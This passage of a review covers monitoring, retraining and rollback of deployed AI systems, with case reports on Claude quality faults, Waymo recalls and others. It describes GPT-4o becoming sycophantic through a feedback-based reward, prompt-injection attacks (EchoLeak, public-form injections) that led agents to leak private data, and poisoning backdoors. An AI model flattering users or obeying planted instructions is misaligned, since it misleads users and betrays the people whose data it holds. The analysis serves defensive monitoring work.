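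A single score can also hide a change in behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's moral judgements in June and August under the same version name. One component of its bias halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The share of runs in which the model reasoned before answering also rose from 59% to 100%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months. The API name was the same both times, but the provider could point it at an updated version.

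Most of these studies used APIs, and their results may not apply to the chat products that many people use. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to APIs and chat products within seconds of each other. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were slightly more consistent. Changing the API's settings did not reliably remove the difference. A law office whose staff use a chat website should therefore test the website, even if somebody else already monitors the API.

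## Tests of monitoring, retraining and rollback

A hospital needs to learn within days or weeks that its risk model's performance has declined, and then it has to choose a repair. In tests from 2025 and 2026, monitors that had no access to the correct answers missed many harmful changes, and one common detector raised an alarm every day although nothing had changed. Retraining helped a great deal in some experiments and almost not at all in others.

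### How a drift detector compares two periods

A drift detector stores data from a reference period, such as the months before release, and compares them with recent data, such as yesterday's admissions. It reduces the difference to a single number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in credit scoring, does this for one input at a time. It sorts cases into groups and calculates

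PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i is the share of cases in group i during the reference period and q_i is the share now.

Suppose 50% of patients had raised lactate in the reference period and 70% have it now. Patients with raised lactate contribute 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067 to the PSI and the others contribute −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102, so the PSI is about 0.17. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the customary thresholds: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The hospital would therefore record a small change. But if 10% of patients with normal lactate and 30% of those with raised lactate deteriorate, as in the earlier example, the expected share of patients who deteriorate has risen from 20% to 24%.

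These thresholds also don't account for sample size. The PSI is 0.17 both for a split of 14 to 6 among 20 patients and for a split of 700 to 300 among 1,000. Chance alone produces a split at least as uneven as the first about 12% of the time, but would practically never produce the second. If nothing has changed and the reference period contains many cases, the average PSI is roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of recent cases. With ten groups and 50 recent cases, that is 0.18, so noise alone would usually look like drift.

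### False alarms

Suppose a monitor tests 50 inputs every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%.

Staff would have to deal with false alarms on about 12 days a month. Too many alarms also do harm. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% significance threshold by the number of tests, lowers the daily chance of a false alarm to about 1%, but each test then needs a larger change to trigger an alarm.

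Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on census data for 30 simulated days without drift. With a threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150 records, and on none at 300 or more. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one day with a false alarm at every sample size.

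Singh then gradually shifted the recorded ages over ten days, with 200 records a day. On average, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a 5-year shift after 7.4 days and a 20-year shift after 2 days. The PSI took 5.2 and 2.6 days, respectively. Maximum mean discrepancy, a method that compares all the inputs at once, never detected either shift at its default settings.

The false-alarm counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test look too low. At the 5% level Singh used, even one test a day should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but the average was about 0.2. Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables give identical counts with and without it. The PSI results are more believable because they fit what the formula predicts for small samples.

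Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alerts at once. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory that uses a neural network to look for remaining leukaemia cells. The laboratory counts a shift as drift only if at least five samples from the same day deviate in the same direction. Over six months, 26 of 874 samples triggered an alert, but no day met this threshold.

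That rule should produce hardly any false alarms, but it is slow. The laboratory analysed about seven samples per working day. If a new reagent pushed one sample in three out of range, five of seven would deviate on only about 5% of days, so the rule would typically take a month to react.

### Detectors that use correct answers

When outcomes are available, a detector can monitor the model's mistakes as well as its inputs. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared both approaches on artificial streams of 20,000 cases in which either the relation between inputs and answers or only the inputs changed halfway through. It also compared them on streams without any change.

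| Detector | What it watches | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | Mistakes | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| ADWIN | Mistakes | 18% | 60% in one type of stream | 56–5,320 |
| Page–Hinkley | Mistakes | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | Inputs | 0% | Every change in P(y\|x) | 1,000 |
| Oda's detector | Inputs and answers | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda's detector separately estimates how much the inputs have changed and how much the relation between inputs and answers has changed, so its alarm also indicates what kind of change occurred. This makes detection slower. A delay of 500 to 1,650 cases would last two to seven weeks at a hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, and late outcomes would add to it. When Oda delayed the correct answers by 1,000 cases, a detection that had taken 1,300 cases took 2,300.

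The perfect scores come from 40 runs on simple artificial data, which are too few to rule out an error rate of up to about 9%. Oda also tested the detector on insect measurements containing five documented changes, and it found all five. Neither test resembles a hospital where treatments, patients and software change together.

### Estimating performance without correct answers

Some monitors try to estimate whether a model is failing before any outcomes are known. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method, D3M. It creates many slightly different versions of a model's final layer, all consistent with the training data, and measures how often the most deviant one disagrees with the original. D3M raises an alarm if this disagreement is more frequent on new cases than on familiar ones.

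The researchers set every method to a false-alarm rate of 10% and tested them on three datasets where the model's accuracy was known to have fallen. The table shows how often some of the methods noticed this from 50 cases:

| Method | Heart disease records | Photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, which also uses disagreement | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
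| H-divergence, which compares distributions | 37% | 4% | 23% |

Raising alarms at random in 10% of tests would have beaten the 4% results. The classifier was the best method on heart records but useless on the photographs, so an operator cannot assume that a method that works on one dataset will work on another. D3M was more consistent across datasets, but its results on heart records varied widely between runs. Detectron did better on two of the three datasets, but it needs the original training data and has to train further models during monitoring, which may be impractical for a hospital with strict privacy rules.

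Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days of hospital admission. The model's performance hardly declined in the years after its training, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older patients, D3M and the other methods all detected the decline in performance.

Importance weighting estimates the model's current accuracy from old cases with known outcomes, giving more weight to the kinds of patient that have become more common. If patients with raised lactate go from 50% to 70% of admissions, each old case with raised lactate counts 1.4 times and each of the others 0.6 times. The method assumes that patients with the same recorded values still face the same risk.

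A software fault can break that assumption. Suppose the laboratory system records half of raised lactate results as normal, so the share of patients with raised lactate seems to fall from 50% to 25%. Importance weighting would then estimate that 15% of patients will deteriorate, although the true figure is still 20% because the patients themselves have not changed.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much error this mistake causes in performance estimates for a model that predicts which users will cancel a music subscription. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which assumes instead that the users are the same and only the recording of their data has changed. The figures are average errors in the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

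| What really changed | Assume no decline | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity data went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was true but did worse than no method when it was false. The researchers then combined the two by reproducing the known software faults on old data and reweighting the result. In tests with missing data, this cut the error for the subscription model to 0.07, from 0.10 with importance weighting alone. But they specified which faults had occurred, and the estimates became less accurate when they left some out. For a model of loan defaults with missing data, assuming no decline in F1 was slightly more accurate.

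*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) also proves that collecting more unlabelled data cannot reveal an unrestricted change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that drift can amplify a model's biases, which then distort performance estimates based on the model's own confidence. Its remedy is to add the predictions of a second, independent model.

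### Checks by people

An email assistant's work produces no automatic feedback on whether it was correct, so somebody has to check it. Suppose the law office checks 100 random summaries a week, the assistant normally makes a serious mistake in 5% of them, and the office investigates whenever a week's sample contains ten or more such mistakes. It would investigate needlessly in about 3% of weeks. If the error rate doubled, the office would notice in the first week 55% of the time and within three weeks 91% of the time. Random samples are nearly useless for finding rare faults, though. A backdoor that affected one message in 10,000 would turn up in the sample about once in two years.

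The people who check an AI system's output can also change how they judge it over time. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026), four staff members at each of two British hospital trusts reviewed AI findings on chest X-rays. Each reader accepted or rejected the findings for 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. The rate of agreement stayed about the same at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70% to a little over 80%, according to the researchers' statistical model.

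This could mean that the readers had learned when to trust the software or that they had stopped looking carefully. The study cannot show which is true because nobody had established the correct findings. The overall rise is also uncertain because each trust had only four readers, and at the second trust one reader trended upwards and another downwards. A hospital could learn more by occasionally including X-rays with known errors in the AI's findings and counting how many of those errors the readers catch.

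### Checking that similar inputs get similar outputs

In *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that stores every input and output. When a new input arrives, the monitor searches for earlier inputs within a distance ε of it and raises an alarm if any of their outputs differs from the new one by more than δ. The distance can be based on the pixels of images, the meaning of images or the details in people's records. When it is based on people's records, the monitor checks whether similar people receive similar treatment.

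On sequences that included adversarial images, an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 broke this rule about five times as often as one trained to be robust. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, robust training made little difference. The main practical problem is that the history keeps growing. For large photographs, a search split across 16 processor threads took about 0.6 seconds per image and needed 65 gigabytes of memory.

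The monitor does not need correct answers, but it cannot detect a consistent mistake. If the laboratory changed its units for every patient, similar patients would receive similarly wrong scores. The monitor would also miss an altered image if no similar image had come before. It seems most useful against an attacker who sends many slightly different versions of one input to find one that works, since those versions lie close together.

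### Monitoring language models, and monitoring with them

Monitors for conversations have done poorly so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replayed recorded sessions that contained a known change. The best configuration detected it 6.7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm level. In another test, the researchers developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. On the first model, a rule that works without access to the correct answers flagged 11 of 18 deteriorating conversations, but also 6 of 12 stable ones. On the second, it flagged 16 of 18 deteriorating conversations and 3 of 12 stable ones.

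Part of the difficulty is that answers started to get worse at the first turn of a conversation, before the monitor had collected any reference data. The monitor therefore treated the decline as normal. An operator could avoid this by collecting the reference data from short, separate questions.

If a language model judges the answers, the judge can change too. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that uses a hosted model as its judge. Changing the prompt or response format shifted the AUROC of one judge, o3, by about 0.04 and made GPT-5 and Gemini noticeably worse, so an unannounced model update might have a similar effect. MOSS records the average score and alert rate of every run and compares them with earlier runs. An operator would also need to have the judge rescore a fixed set of old cases to tell whether the judge or the search results had changed.

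### Recalibration and new thresholds

Staff cannot tell from an alarm alone how to respond. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, give the example of a website where visits by younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in older visitors, the operator should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the model needs retraining. If a software change has corrupted the visit counts, engineers need to repair the data. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises laboratories to investigate the cause before retraining.

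The least intrusive repair to a risk model is recalibration. The hospital fits the earlier calibration formula, with its intercept a and slope b, to recent outcomes and uses it to correct every new prediction. In the earlier sepsis example, b stays at 1 and a is ln 2.25, or 0.81, which turns a score of 20% into the correct 36%. The hospital needs far fewer outcomes than it would for retraining because it estimates only two numbers. But recalibration with a positive b keeps patients in the same order, so it could not have reversed the fall in AUROC that Kopanitsa measured in four hospital systems.

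The hospital could instead change the threshold at which the ward calls a doctor. If it wants a call at a true risk of 36%, it can lower the threshold to 20% and leave the scores alone. The ward would then call a doctor for the right patients, but a doctor who saw "20%" on the screen would still underestimate the danger. Changing the threshold makes more sense when the scores are accurate but the number of staff available to respond has changed.

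### When retraining is worth the cost

Retraining can restore a model's accuracy after the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as long as there are enough recent outcomes to learn from. Oda compared a model left alone with one retrained on 2,000 new labelled cases after each alarm. When that relation had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% in one type of stream and from 86.7% to 91.7% in another. When only the inputs had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. For the hospital with 1,000 admissions a month, that gain of 0.2 percentage points would have required two months of outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests on inputs alone can prompt unnecessary retraining.

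Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treated the timing of retraining as a question of cost. They minimised

α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in all periods,

where α is the cost of one retraining relative to the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Over eight periods with α = 0.9, a retraining at the start must raise accuracy by more than 11 percentage points on average to pay for itself.

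Their own method, UPF, forecasts how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be and takes account of the uncertainty. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall:

| Policy | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain after a drift alarm (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
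| Retrain at a fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |

The drift alarm triggered one retraining at every price, which was too few when retraining was cheap and too many when it was expensive. UPF had the lowest cost over a range of retraining prices on six of the seven datasets. CARA, another method that considers cost, did slightly better on the seventh, which covers flight delays, so the paper's claim that UPF consistently beat the alternatives is a little too strong.

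These experiments assume that correct answers arrive after every period and that the operator can put a price on a mistake. An airline might manage this for a wrong delay forecast, but a hospital would find it much harder when the model misses a patient's deterioration. The hospital would also have to include the work of validating each new version in the cost of retraining.

### Continual learning, forgetting and replacement

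Continual learning updates an existing model in small steps as data arrive. This avoids building a new model each time but risks the catastrophic forgetting that Guan and colleagues describe. An average score can hide this forgetting. If a rare condition makes up 1% of admissions and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points.

Patterns learned from older data may also become useful again. In the insect data, Oda found that the relation between inputs and answers was nearly the same in three of the six periods because the temperature had returned to earlier values. A model trained only on the latest period would have had to relearn that relation. Mixing older examples into each update can reduce this risk, but it slows adaptation when those examples no longer apply.

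In the earlier poisoning experiments, further training weakened a planted brand preference but not a malicious command. These results show how hard it is to predict what further training will erase, so an operator cannot rely on it to remove something harmful or to preserve a useful ability.

Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy*, propose that developers retest a model on every earlier measure after any change, even a minor one. They have not yet tried their framework in practice. The advice would be sensible even where a regulator has approved a type of update in advance, because that approval does not show that a particular update worked.

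Replacing the whole model is the most intrusive repair. It can add new abilities, but none of the old model's test results apply to the new one. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns particularly against changing a language model and its prompt at the same time, because staff then cannot tell which change caused a problem. It recommends testing each change separately before testing them together.

### Retraining on the system's own effects

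A successful model can bias the data used to train its replacement. Suppose 30% of untreated patients with raised lactate deteriorate, early treatment halves this to 15%, and the ward calls a doctor whenever the score exceeds 20%. The first model scores these patients at 30%, so doctors treat them and 15% deteriorate. A model retrained on those outcomes scores them at 15%, so the ward stops calling doctors and 30% deteriorate again.

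More of the same data would not break the cycle, and audits may miss it because, as Kopanitsa notes, they rely on the same altered outcomes. The hospital would have to record who received early treatment and estimate what would have happened without it, which is difficult if nearly every high-risk patient gets treated.

A model can reinforce its mistakes more directly if it learns from its own outputs. Suppose the email assistant sorts messages by urgency, gets 10% of them wrong, and learns from its own labels unless a user corrects them. If users correct one mistake in four, 7.5% of the labels in the next training round are wrong. These errors are systematic because they repeat what the assistant already misunderstands. A malicious user could also submit false corrections, and the assistant would learn from them as it does from honest ones.

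One proposed safeguard is a drift alarm on the retraining data. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) tested this in a system that combines the answers of several language models and regularly estimates from labelled data how reliable each one is. One model turned hostile after a period of good behaviour. When a fifth of the new data came from after the change, the reliability estimates shifted by 0.074, more than twice the 0.033 expected from chance. When only a tenth of the data came from after the change, the estimates shifted by 0.036, too close to chance to notice.

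Poisoners often need far less than a tenth of the data. Sun and colleagues showed this with models given 10 to 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones. Retraining more often on smaller batches would make a burst of poisoned examples easier to detect. Fifty poisoned examples are 5% of a batch of 1,000 but 25% of a batch of 200, while the random noise only roughly doubles. An attacker could respond by spreading the examples over many batches.

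A developer can also keep a trusted test set that no user can alter, and reject any update that lowers the model's score on it. This should catch updates that reduce general quality, but not ones that add a backdoor.

### Releasing a new version and going back

In shadow running, a new model receives real inputs alongside the old one, and staff compare the results without acting on the new model's output. This exposes problems that arise on real data at no risk to patients, but it cannot show how doctors would respond to the new scores. It is also a poor test of an agent, because software has to block the new version's emails and commands, so the agent never encounters their real consequences.

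Gradual release gives the new version to a small share of users first. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500 requests and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first 3,000. If it does appear, somebody still has to recognise it. Comparing the new version with the old one can mislead if the first users are unusual, such as enthusiastic volunteers from one department. The comparison would not reveal a fault that affects both versions equally, such as a broken laboratory connection.

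Regression tests repeat a fixed set of questions after every change and compare the results with staff-approved answers. They are especially important for hosted language models. *AI Assurance* gives the example of a travel assistant that, after a quiet model update, sometimes stops recommending non-stop flights first. No software error occurs, so ordinary monitoring of errors and delays would not catch the change. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that operators take between a day and several weeks to detect such changes.

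Frequent testing need not cost much. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that tracking one token's probabilities every hour costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The office could use this tracking to decide when to run its full test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes similar methods, which record a model's answers and later check for differences. If the provider made a harmful change before the first recording, these methods would treat it as normal. A regression test based on approved answers could still catch the change, but only if one of its questions covered the affected ability.

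Rollback is quickest when the team has prepared for it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories agree in advance on the thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping the system, and that every update have a recorded version, a responsible approver and a rollback plan. The saved version must include the surrounding software. If the laboratory has since switched from milligrams to millimoles, restoring the old model without the old unit conversion would create a new fault.

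Some harm remains after a rollback. The law office's old assistant would still read any false memories that the newer one had stored, and the office can't take back emails that the newer one sent. If the provider has retired the old model, the office may be unable to roll back at all.

Staff also need records to find out when a fault began and which version is safe. In the chest X-ray study, Luis and colleagues could not analyse the image and prediction data from one trust, because the monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they tried to extract it too late.

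## Case reports of manipulation and quality loss in service

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. The company announced on 12 September that it had found the causes. It had been running regular evaluations and releasing changes to small groups of users first, but neither precaution had revealed the problem.

### Three server faults behind the 2025 complaints about Claude

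Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three unrelated faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | Began | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Servers inserted tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September |
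| A compiler fault sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouting affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

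The early fault would barely have changed the score on an ordinary test. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, and every misrouted question gets a wrong answer. With 0.8% misrouted, the score falls to 79.4%, a smaller change than the 1.3 percentage points by which chance typically moves a score on 1,000 questions. With 16% misrouted, the score falls to 67%. That drop would be obvious, but it would appear only if the test questions passed through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

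The compiler fault dated back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token. They added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behaviour could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic moved to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

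Anthropic gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change.

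Anthropic disclosed the problem in stages. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice in which the company admitted to 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1. He found the admission notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved and gave 4 September as the end of the misrouting. According to the later technical account, Anthropic finished rolling out the fix to its own platform only by 16 September. Customers who trusted the 9 September notice may have stopped looking for a fault that was still there.

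### Three product changes in Claude Code

Similar complaints returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces them to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a customer who monitored only the API would have seen nothing wrong.

| Change | Purpose | Introduced | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
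| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April |
| Older reasoning deleted from sessions idle for more than an hour | Faster return to old sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write briefly | Less wordy answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Before Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium, its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. It explained the change to users in the product, but they soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and after 34 days it reversed the decision. Anthropic had misjudged what customers wanted, and a larger test suite would probably not have prevented that.

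The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps a record of its reasoning, which lets it see why it made earlier edits. The software was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back after a long break. Instead it deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

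The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and employees' own use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

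Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the company already knew about, and there is no count of the false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

The brevity instruction set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction. A drop in one of many evaluations may be due to chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop.

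Small losses like this take many test questions to detect. If a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, a test needs about 2,900 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer are enough if both versions answer the same questions, because some of the random variation then cancels out.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* collects users' objections to this account. One suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and cited shorter waits as an excuse. Another argued that a company that publishes benchmark results should tell users when it changes the system prompt. A third reported that the brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

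InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner, with less study beforehand, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Customers can rarely check a provider's account against their own records in this way. Her findings fit the causes that Anthropic named, but session files alone cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether users had started to set different tasks.

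After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations. Seven months later, its evaluations missed the deletion bug and the brevity problem. Anthropic may still have kept its promise, since the earlier faults were in the servers and the later ones were in product code and instructions. The company now says more employees will use the exact public version, and every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of tests for each model.

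### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had realised that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

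OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In a made-up example, a user presents a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.82 to 0.74. If approval makes up 60%, the flattering answer does, 0.82 to 0.66. Whenever approval counts for more than a third, the flattering answer gets more reward, so training makes the model more flattering.

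Before the release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users. The results looked good, but like the training, they relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and on which answers people preferred. A model will tend to do well on a test that measures what it was trained to maximize. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good as well, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

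Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's published rules for its models. OpenAI therefore had a written rule against flattery but no release test to enforce it.

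OpenAI's public explanation improved within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company mainly attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it disclosed the testers' doubts and the missing test, and admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. OpenAI found the problem much faster than Anthropic found its server faults, probably because there was one recent release to suspect and users could see the flattery. A law office might not notice as quickly if its assistant began to praise weak legal arguments, because the lawyers who wrote them might well click the thumbs-up.

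### Prompt injection in office software

Nobody attacked Claude or GPT-4o in these cases. Deliberate manipulation of public AI systems dates back to at least March 2016, when users got Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay to post racist and abusive messages, leading Microsoft to withdraw it within a day.

The closest real counterpart to the law office's email assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot. Hive Security dates its discovery to June 2025 and describes it as the first prompt injection shown to work on a production AI system without any action by the user. Beam AI, which sells AI agents, says the attacker sent one email with hidden instructions. When Copilot read the email during a routine summary, it collected data from the user's files and workplace messages and sent it out through a trusted Microsoft domain. Antivirus software and firewalls did not help because the attack consisted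 of ordinary language.

Microsoft first learned of the flaw from a private report, then repaired it on its own servers. Beam AI found no evidence that anyone had exploited it earlier, but this is only weak reassurance, because an attack that installs no malware and sends data through a trusted domain leaves investigators little to find. The flaw's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 reflects how much damage an attack could do and doesn't measure how many people had tried one.

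Attackers can also put instructions in text that an organisation invites the public to submit. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, describes flaws in two platforms for building agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Instructions entered in public forms made the agents disclose private data, and both companies issued patches.

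The database, which uses AI to write its summaries, classifies this as an incident rather than a hazard because data left the systems. That could also happen when a security researcher demonstrates a flaw, so the classification does not establish that criminals stole anything. The case does show that the weakness was present in products on sale. An agent that reads a stranger's form and can then send private records has the combination of permissions that rules outside the model are meant to prevent.

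People are planting instructions for AI agents on web pages. *awesome ai agent attacks*, a public list of incidents, includes an April 2026 report from Google Workspace of a 32% rise in pages that contain them. That percentage does not show how many such pages there were or how many agents followed the instructions.

There is even less evidence of harm from poisoned training data. Nobody has linked the misleading pages that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in public training data to a change in any model. A successful backdoor would be especially unlikely to appear in a case report, because it is designed to go unnoticed.

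### Waymo's robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis kept entering closed freeway lanes in 2026, even after a software update meant to prevent this. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes the first cases. On 11 April, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

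The filing gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated 3,871 cars between 16 and 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one.

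It was not enough, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), another car tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, and video of it spread widely on social media. Waymo then changed its operating limits to keep its cars away from freeway closures. *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes only three days later.

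On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide the same day. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its fixes work. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles on 19 November but was still developing the remedy at the end of the month, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

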